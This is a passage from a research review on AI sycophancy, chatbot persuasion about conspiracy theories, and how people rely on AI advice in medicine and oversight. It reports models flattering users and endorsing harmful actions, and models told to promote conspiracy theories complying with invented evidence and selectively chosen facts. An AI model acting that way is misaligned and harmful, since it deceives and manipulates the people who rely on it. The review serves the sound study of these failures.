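The third experiment tested the effects of information and flattery separately. Its 1,183 participants talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some of the agreeable chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated the participant, and the researchers split the disagreeable chatbots in the same way. One-sided facts were the main cause of changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, and validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. Removing the compliments without changing the selection of facts would therefore make a chatbot less pleasant but leave its influence much the same. In the experiment on ranked-choice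 voting, the slant of the information also affected attitudes more than the sycophantic tone did.

None of these political questions has an agreed answer, so becoming less certain about them is not automatically an improvement. A chatbot that gives a supporter of gun control only the facts against it is as one-sided as one that gives only the facts in favour. The disagreeing chatbot may still be useful to someone who has heard only one side.

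### Personal conflicts

Flattery could do more direct harm when the question is whether to apologise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o, versions of Claude and Gemini, and open models such as Llama 3. The researchers gave them 3,027 requests for advice and 6,560 statements describing harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. They also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong in all 2,000 posts.

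The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which appears to be a gap in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions, and the average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49. A relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there was zero. It was zero because only posts that readers had condemned were included, so no model could have sided with the writer less often than humans did.

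The rates also leave out answers that took no clear side. For the harmful actions, such as forging signatures, the typical model gave a clear verdict in only 1,432 of 6,560 cases. Endorsing 47% of those amounts to about one in ten of all the harmful statements, which is still a lot but much less than half.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who received approval and people who received disapproval.

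| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This omission resembles the one-sided facts in the political experiments, although Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether it caused the effect.

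The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people know much more about their own quarrels than a chatbot does. The experiments had no neutral group, and when the researchers tried neutral replies, people often read them as approval. The gap of about one point in the live chats could therefore mean that approval raised people's confidence, that disapproval lowered it, or both. Disapproval matched the verdict of human readers in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had established who was right in the live chats, and a chatbot that always disapproved must have been unfair to some of the 800 participants.

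### Why users don't correct for agreement

In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users who expect slanted advice can correct for the slant. To do this with an agreeable chatbot, they must notice that it is slanted, but Rathje and colleagues found that participants saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. When participants could choose, they chose the agreeable ones.

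Cheng and colleagues also found that people preferred approving replies. People rated these replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. They also had more trust in the source's competence and integrity. Many described the approving chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, approval had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was more objective.

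Telling people that they are dealing with an AI doesn't solve the problem. In that experiment, an AI wrote all of the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. Participants who were told that they were dealing with an AI trusted it less and rated its replies lower, but its approval influenced them just as much. Changing the tone from warm to neutral made no significant difference to participants' judgements either.

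Vanity explains some of this, but a reasonable person would also trust a source more after it agreed with her. Suppose she is 80% sure of a claim and thinks a new chatbot is equally likely to be always right or to answer yes or no at random. She would expect a chatbot that is always right to agree with her 80% of the time and a random one to agree 50% of the time. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the chatbot is always right by 0.8/0.5, which raises the probability from 50% to about 62%. Disagreement multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5, which lowers the probability from 50% to about 29%. This reasoning is sound if her 80% is well calibrated, but if she is overconfident, it leads her to distrust a chatbot that could have corrected her.

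This also gives companies a commercial reason to build agreeable chatbots. Cheng and colleagues argue that market forces are unlikely to fix the problem and that regulators should require sycophancy tests before release. But they measured what people said they would do after one session, so their results don't show whether people keep returning to a chatbot whose advice has lost them a friend.

### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

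The best-known evidence that chatbots can weaken a false belief comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a model long out of date by December 2026, condensed each answer into a single statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis excluded anyone who rated it below 50. The researchers then gave the model each participant's reasons and instructed it to persuade the participant out of the belief. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group discussed a neutral topic with the same model.

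Belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who argued with the AI than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. These are reductions of about a fifth. In the first experiment, 27% of the people who argued with the AI ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers contacted the participants in that experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. The result held even assuming that the 14% who did not reply had returned to their original level of belief.

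In June 2026 *Science*, which published the study, attached a warning to it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. That September, Costello and colleagues posted corrected files in *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the researchers still report a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasts for two months. The exact figures above come from the original version. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the finding in two experiments of their own.

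### What made the arguments work

Many psychologists had thought that evidence would do little to persuade people who hold a belief because it meets an emotional or social need. The eight-minute chat might have worked for reasons other than its evidence, such as the AI's patience or apparent neutrality. Costello, Pennycook and Rand therefore repeated the experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), removing one feature at a time. The first study used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2.

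| Version of the conversation | Participants | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **First study (GPT-4)** | | |
| Standard | 333 | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
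| **Second study (GPT-5.2)** | | |
| Standard | 336 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 364 | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 203 | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the AI still said that the theory was false, but it used analogies, stories and emotional appeals, such as asking people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Part of the remaining 3.8-point fall in belief may not have come from the AI's arguments, since belief fell by 1.4 points in the second study even when people talked about something else.

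The experiment is less conclusive about the other features. The first study could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half the size of the standard effect, so it could have missed a contribution of two or three points from a friendly tone or apparent neutrality. A single message had an estimated 79% of the standard effect, so a conversation may also add something. The instruction to avoid facts also removed sources and precise detail, so the experiment doesn't show which of the three matters.

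In other experiments, the source of the message mattered little. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested 955 people, and their belief in conspiracies fell by similar amounts whether they thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. In *Just the Facts*, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the effect among people with low trust was still almost 11 points in an analysis that combined the second study with the 2024 experiments.

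Two follow-up studies tested beliefs that might be harder to change. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One version of the AI tailored its information to the participant's claim, and another tailored its appeal to the participant's values. Both reduced belief, with no significant difference between them. The AI checked the participant's claims in both versions, so the result doesn't show that facts are unnecessary.

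The other follow-up is harder to explain if facts are what change people's minds. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) covers conversations about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and about the killing of Charlie Kirk, held while both stories were developing. Investigators had published little that could contradict a theory, yet the conversations still reduced belief. More was known about the gunman and his motives in the Kirk case, and the AI relied heavily on that information. There was also some sign that the effect lasted, as people who had argued with the AI about the first attempt on Trump's life were less receptive to conspiracy theories about the second.

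Political persuasion seems to depend on facts too. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment with nearly 77,000 people in the UK and 91,000 conversations. *Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, reports that the most effective strategy on UK political issues was having the AI supply large quantities of facts and evidence.

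### The same method can mislead

People usually can't check a chatbot's facts during a conversation, so invented facts might persuade them as well as real ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers told a chatbot to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

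With a version of GPT-4o that had almost all of its safeguards removed, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. With the ordinary GPT-4o, the changes were 11.9 and 12.9 points. Neither difference was statistically significant, so on average the chatbot was not measurably more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Very large changes, however, were more common when it did. In the first of these experiments, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory lowered their belief by at least 40 points, while 7% of those who heard the case for one raised theirs by that much.

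One participant began 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. The researchers then had the chatbot correct what it had said, and the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced how much it raised belief in conspiracy theories when promoting them, from 11.9 points to 4.6. It lowered belief by 11.0 points when refuting them, almost the same as before. There were two reasons for the smaller rise. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, the model didn't do so, often because the accurate information led it to argue against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, it argued for the theory but was less persuasive. The published averages imply that belief rose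 by about 7.8 points in those conversations, so the weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.6.

A rule against false statements is therefore only a partial safeguard. Even without the rule, most of what GPT-4o said in favour of conspiracy theories was accurate. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points with the unrestricted model, 11.5 with the ordinary one and 5.1 with the one told to be truthful. The model misled people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, much as the "factual" bot did in Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

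The last experiment used four models released between mid-2025 and early 2026, with their normal safeguards. The researchers told the models they could invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the researchers told each model to promote the participant's theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Claims that were false | Average change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
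| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations, so people who might have been misled became more sceptical instead. The other three models complied nearly every time. Of those three, Claude Opus 4.6 made the fewest false claims but raised belief at least as much as the other two, which again suggests that misleading people doesn't require many outright lies. This evidence isn't conclusive, because it comes from only four models and they differ in many other ways.

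People seem to be more careful about what they pass on than about what they believe. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory and rated how likely they were to share it. When the chatbot argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by about 24 percentage points, but when it argued for one, that share rose by less than nine points with any of the models. Nobody posted anything, so the study measured only what people said they would do.

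Corrections worked well in these experiments. In the first, after a second conversation corrected the false case, people who had heard it ended up 5.8 points below where they had started. But the correction came immediately, and the researchers also told participants that the AI had misled them, which doesn't happen when a chatbot misleads someone at home.

### Which experiments resemble ordinary use?

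People who believe a conspiracy theory rarely ask a chatbot to talk them out of it. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the researchers instructed the chatbot to do this, and participants had no say. The agreeable chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live chats also followed instructions, but it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do by default. For advice about a quarrel, the agreeable chatbot, which strengthened people's views, is therefore closer to normal use than Costello and colleagues' chatbot or the disapproving chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

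For factual questions about politics, ordinary use looks less worrying. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 people in the UK. In the week before the 2024 general election, up to 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, then ran randomised trials in which 2,858 people researched political issues by either talking to an AI or searching the internet. Both methods increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones, to the same extent across the issues, models and instructions tested.

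These trials measured knowledge and the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues measured attitudes, so both sets of results can be right. A voter could learn several facts about immigration from a chatbot and still become more extreme if the facts all favoured one side. Matching an internet search is also a modest standard, given how much Leung and Urminsky's participants changed their beliefs after reading one-sided search results.

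Chatbots that aren't told to agree or argue fall somewhere between agreeable and argumentative ones. Those in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment favoured the user's leaning but still brought opposing users closer together. A model's behaviour also depends on where people use it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a 2026 audit, reports that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as sycophancy, through the programming interface that researchers often use as it did in the normal chat window. Experiments that use this interface may therefore exaggerate how agreeable a model is with the public. In the chat window, GPT-5 pushed back more than GPT-4o and was less sycophantic.

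Unlike ordinary users, the participants were also paid to finish. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, 5% of the people assigned to argue with the AI about their conspiracy theory dropped out before the final rating, compared with 2.4% of those who discussed an unrelated topic and 0.8% of those who read a single message. An unpaid user who dislikes being contradicted can close the window after the first reply or switch to a more agreeable chatbot.

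## Do people accept AI advice because it matches their own judgement?

People can still reject an AI answer that contradicts them. Researchers have studied this mainly in professionals who form their own judgement before seeing an AI's recommendation. The AI in these studies was an image classifier or a mock-up, not a chatbot. This simplifies the test in one respect, because the advice couldn't change with the wording of a question.

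In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave mental health professionals and psychology students patient descriptions and recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their own initial diagnoses. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of advice that differed from their diagnoses.

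Police officers reacted similarly in an experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), reported in *Just Like I Thought*. In 294 exercises, 124 Dutch officers chose between two locations for helping to seal off the area around a crime, and a mock AI recommended one of them. After a cash machine robbery, for example, it might recommend a spot near the highway, where officers expect robbers to go, or one elsewhere. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged about 5.3 when the advice matched officers' expectations and 4.9 when it didn't. Explaining the recommendation made no significant difference. Each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of following the advice by about 1.3.

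Selten and colleagues used interviews to work out what officers expect, and did not ask each participant for a judgement before showing the advice. The exercises also had no right answer, so they can't show that officers were wrong to trust matching advice more.

People don't always trust an AI answer more when it matches what they expected. Li, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Improving Quality or Catering to Users?*, varied whether an LLM's answer matched the user's expectations and whether its information was good or poor. Matching answers took less mental effort to process. A match raised trust in low-quality answers but lowered it in high-quality ones. Perhaps people given a good answer want to learn something from it, and are disappointed if it tells them what they expected. A poor answer has few other merits, so people may judge it by whether it agrees with them. If the result holds up, a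 match increases trust in the answers that most need checking.

### When the AI agrees with a wrong judgement

An AI can make the same mistake as the person using it. Rosenbacke (2025), in a doctoral thesis on clinicians and AI, calls the resulting error false confirmation. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

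The share was smaller in a larger dataset. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports an experiment in which clinicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and later with an AI that explained its diagnoses. In their *Reply to* Rosenbacke and two colleagues, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) published a full breakdown of 1,508 diagnoses by 109 clinicians.

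| Before the clinician saw the advice | Cases | Kept the first diagnosis | Changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician and AI both right | 853 | 795 (93%) | 58 (7%) |
| Clinician and AI both wrong | 150 | 131 (87%) | 19 (13%) |
| Clinician wrong, AI right | 359 | 160 (45%) | 199 (55%) |
| Clinician right, AI wrong | 146 | 82 (56%) | 64 (44%) |

Clinicians kept 87% of the wrong diagnoses that the AI agreed with, but only 45% of those it contradicted. The 131 wrong diagnoses they kept after the AI agreed made up about a third of the 413 errors that remained at the end.

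It is less clear that the AI's agreement did harm. The clinicians had made those mistakes without help, and would probably have repeated most of them without advice. At least two weeks passed between the two diagnoses, so some people would have changed their minds anyway, as they did in 7% of the cases where they and the AI were both right. To measure the effect of agreement, researchers would need a group that diagnosed the same lesions twice without an AI.

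Rosbach and colleagues tested for the effect by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated again with help from an AI model that was highly accurate on about half of the images. The researchers then analysed cases where the experts were wrong both times. When the AI's estimate was within 15 percentage points of the expert's first estimate and wrong in the same direction, it had a weight of 0.60 in the final estimate, compared with 0.25 for the expert's first estimate. When the AI's estimate was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The experts were also more confident after close advice, averaging 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24.

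These weights are weaker evidence of bias than they look, for two reasons. If an expert's first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 45%, any final estimate between them is close to both, so it is hard to tell which one the expert followed. Rosbach and colleagues also required the expert and the AI to err in the same direction in the close cases but not in the distant ones. On a simpler measure, the difference between close and distant advice is much smaller. The experts moved about 55% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's when the advice was close and 49% when it was distant.

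Some of the images came with a ten-second timer. Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but concluded that it weakened the bias. They based this on how far experts' final estimates were from the AI's. Each extra point of difference between an expert's first estimate and the AI's left the final estimate 0.65 of a point further away without the timer and 0.56 with it. But the experts also gave the AI's advice more weight under time pressure, which would itself bring their final estimates closer to the AI's. Both findings may therefore reflect people relying more on the AI when hurried.

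The rise in confidence fits earlier research. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites experiments in which advice close to people's own estimates made them more confident, even when it barely changed those estimates. Whether the added confidence was justified depends on where the advice came from.

### When agreement is good evidence

If two people answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right 80% of the time, they will both be right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they will agree on 68% of questions. When they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.64/0.68, or 94%. Someone who is 80% sure of an answer, and then hears it from an equally accurate and independent AI, should therefore become more confident.

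An AI that merely repeats the user's answer adds nothing, and the chance stays at 80%. Between these extremes, suppose that the AI echoes the user on a share e of questions and answers the rest independently, with 80% accuracy. When user and AI agree, the chance that they are right is

(0.64 + 0.16e) ÷ (0.68 + 0.32e).

If the AI echoes the user half the time, an answer they agree on has an 86% chance of being right. A user who believes the AI is independent will feel 94% sure, and will be wrong more than twice as often as she expects.

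The size of e depends on the prompt. If e were 0.03, roughly the effect of a stated belief on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the experiment by Adas and colleagues, the figure for agreement would be just under 94%. If e were 0.70, roughly the effect on Gemini 3 Pro of a request to support or challenge a view, the figure would fall to 83%. Neutral questions help here too, because they make the AI's answer more independent of the user's view.

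In this model, the AI can disagree with the user only on a question it has answered independently. Because the two are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. The user's confidence should therefore fall from 80% to 50%, however often the AI echoes her on other questions. Someone consulting an agreeable AI has reason to give its disagreement more weight than its agreement, which is the opposite of favouring advice that matches their own judgement.

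Two judges who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because some cases are hard for both. Wies and colleagues write that the clinicians' correctness was independent of the AI's because the clinicians made their first diagnoses without advice. But in their table, the clinicians were wrong 509 times out of 1,508 and the AI 296 times. Both were wrong together 150 times, compared with about 100 expected if their mistakes had been independent. When the clinician and the AI agreed, they were right 85% of the time, rather than the expected 89%. A chatbot trained on people's writing may likewise give answers that match its users' misconceptions, even if they don't reveal their views.

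Patients also rely on agreement when they compare a doctor's opinion with an AI's. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), an interview study, describes a participant with persistent stomach pain who suspected a virus. The AI and the doctor both gave recent eating habits as the more likely cause, and the participant trusted the doctor more as a result. This was sensible if the participant had told the AI only about the symptoms, but the agreement would have been weaker evidence if the prompt had included the doctor's opinion.

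### Advice that contradicts a first judgement

Medical ethicists disagree about whether an AI's agreement can replace a second doctor's. *AI and XAI second opinion* summarises the dispute. Kempt and Nagel would accept the AI's opinion as the second opinion unless it differs significantly from the first doctor's, while Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees. The answer depends largely on how often the AI confirms a wrong diagnosis. In the skin lesion data, clinician and AI agreed 1,003 times, and 150 of those diagnoses (15%) were wrong. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, a second doctor would not have reviewed them.

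Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a rule much like Kempt and Nagel's. One person and an AI judge a case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice decides. The researchers simulated this rule using more than 41,000 recorded human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and news headlines. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and makes the final choice. The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so part of the gain came from extra labour.

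The usual arrangement did worse mainly because people held on to their first answers. The AI contradicted a wrong first answer in 21% of cases, and people accepted the correction only 34% of the time. In another 13% of cases it contradicted a right answer, and people kept theirs 80% of the time. Based on these averages, people ended up right in about 52% of disagreements. They would have been right in about 62% if they had always accepted the AI's answer. The second person in the alternative arrangement settled about 62% of disagreements correctly, which is no better than the AI.

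This is better evidence of a harmful bias than any finding about matching advice, because people lost accuracy by rejecting advice that differed from their own view. But how often people reject such advice varies a good deal. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians accepted 79% of the AI recommendations that contradicted their first diagnosis. With the AI's help, they corrected 384 errors but changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The table compares this study with the other two. The skin lesion experiment is also one of Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, so the first two rows overlap.

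| Study | How often the AI was right when it disagreed | How often people switched to its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 62% | 29% |
| Wies and colleagues, skin lesions | 71% | 52% |
| *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* | 76% to 90% | 79% |

People switched more often where the AI was more often right, so they may have some sense of how good a system is. Three overlapping studies can't establish this, especially as the tasks differed in many other ways. Within each study, people were less good at telling which contrary advice to accept. The clinicians diagnosing skin lesions switched in 55% of cases where the AI was right and 44% where it was wrong. Explanations hardly helped, since of the 359 mistakes that the AI correctly contradicted, clinicians kept 170 when it gave only a diagnosis and 160 when it also gave reasons.

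Switching to the AI's answer is also the wrong policy for people who are more accurate than the AI. Wies and colleagues looked separately at 15 clinicians whose unaided accuracy was above the AI's. When the AI disagreed with them, it was right only 13 times out of 39, yet they switched to its answer 19 times. Their errors rose from 26 to 38 out of 205 diagnoses. Some of that rise is probably due to how the group was chosen, because the clinicians were selected for doing well on the first round of about 14 lesions each, and people selected for a good score tend to do less well the next time. Eight of the new errors occurred when the clinician had been right and the AI had agreed, so bad advice is unlikely to have caused them.

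### When the AI answers first

All of these clinicians formed a view before seeing the AI's. When people see the AI's answer first, it can shape their view. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which an initial figure or answer pulls later judgements towards it. Anchoring can look like confirmation bias because the person ends up agreeing with the AI in both cases, but in anchoring the AI's answer helps form the belief rather than matching one the person already held.

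*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists had not recorded their own ratings first, so these errors can't be explained by advice that matched a prior judgement. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a recommendation that radiologists read each image and record their impression before seeing the AI's. This protects against anchoring, but people may defend the impression they recorded.

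Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when people adopt an AI's answer and then try to check it. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the UK each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first gave the probability that each answer was right. They then read an answer from GPT-4 (the June 2023 version), which they knew was usually but not always correct, and revised their probabilities. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes without AI, they gave their final probabilities. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 on what to look up.

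GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. After hours of research, both groups were about as accurate as someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without checking it. The suggestions may not have helped because most were poor. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

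An earlier experiment by the same team, with 192 people and GPT-3.5, also found that people working with the AI were no more accurate than the AI alone. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who discussed the questions with it were right 69%. People who also read its arguments for both answers reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

The evidence of confirmation bias in the main experiment is that people became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them, though their confidence rose less than it did for right answers. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One person who had accepted a wrong answer to a legal question wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

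Finding no contradiction of an AI's answer can be a good reason to feel more confident in it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person is 75% sure of an answer, and that a search finds a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Finding no contradiction multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 0.95/0.70, which raises confidence to 80%. Finding one lowers it to 33%. If 100 people each research a wrong answer, 70 will rise to 80% and 30 will fall to 33%, so their average confidence will drop from 75% to 66%.

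People who interpret their searches correctly should therefore lose confidence in wrong answers on average, but these participants gained confidence. They may have dismissed contrary evidence, which would be confirmation bias. They may also have misunderstood specialist material or overestimated their chances of finding a mistake in 20 minutes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also included only 12 wrong answers, so a few questions with misleading search results could have had a large effect on the result.

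The belief participants were confirming had also come mostly from GPT-4. Before they saw its answers, their average confidence in the right answer was equivalent to about 53%, little better than a coin toss. Unlike the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, they had recorded a first judgement, but they knew too little about the subjects for that judgement to protect them.

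## Why do people follow AI answers that are wrong?

A person who knows too little to judge an AI's answer can still decline to answer the question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found in five experiments with 3,132 people that they rarely do this once an AI answer is available. Participants all received the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

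To make the AI give wrong answers, the researchers chose details so minor that people had written little about them online, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got such questions wrong almost every time. For example, Monica drives a blue Toyota Aygo in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but the model answered that she drives a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car reflected her practical and resourceful nature. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also failed on that question in July 2026, but they often answered the other questions correctly. The accuracy figures below therefore describe what happens when an AI is nearly always wrong, not how often chatbots mislead people.

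### How "I don't know" disappears

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared beside every question whether or not participants wanted it. Some participants also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In the table, the share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two shares.

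| Group | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 7% | 92% | 1% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 34% | 39% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 14% | 79% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, the AI increased wrong answers by 54 percentage points. "I don't know" answers fell by 34 points and right answers fell by 20. Some of the lost right answers would have been lucky guesses, because the marking was generous. For example, "green" counted as correct for the colour of a cartoon turtle, and "a car" for Monica's vehicle.

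People were also much more confident in their answers when they had AI. In one experiment, when no money was at stake, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Yet people with AI got only 10% of the questions right, while people without it got 28% right. Their high confidence makes it unlikely that they were copying the AI's answer just to have something to type.

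Their confidence may also explain why offering money did so little to get people to say "I don't know" again. Under these payment rules, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5, so most answers seemed to them worth giving. But at the rates in the table, people who saw the AI's answers lost an average of 6.5 cents per question and people without AI lost 0.7 cents, while declining every question would have lost nothing. When people could choose whether to ask the AI, though, they asked it less often and got more answers right if money was at stake.

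The participants had no way of knowing that the AI's advice was usually wrong. The paper describes no warning about the AI's record and no feedback on the answers, so people had to go by their experience of other chatbots, which may well have been good. They could therefore have been sensibly delegating to a tool they thought was reliable, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the wrong advice rules this out. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people would stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent with an AI that is usually right. With such an AI, the change would often be an improvement.

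These results seem to conflict with those of Berger and colleagues, whose participants accepted only 34% of the AI's corrections to their wrong answers. But those participants had already given their own answers, while many people in the film experiments probably had no answer to defend.

People follow wrong AI answers even to problems they could solve, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes it from cognitive offloading, in which a tool supports a person's judgement without replacing it. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball.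 Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult an AI whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled.

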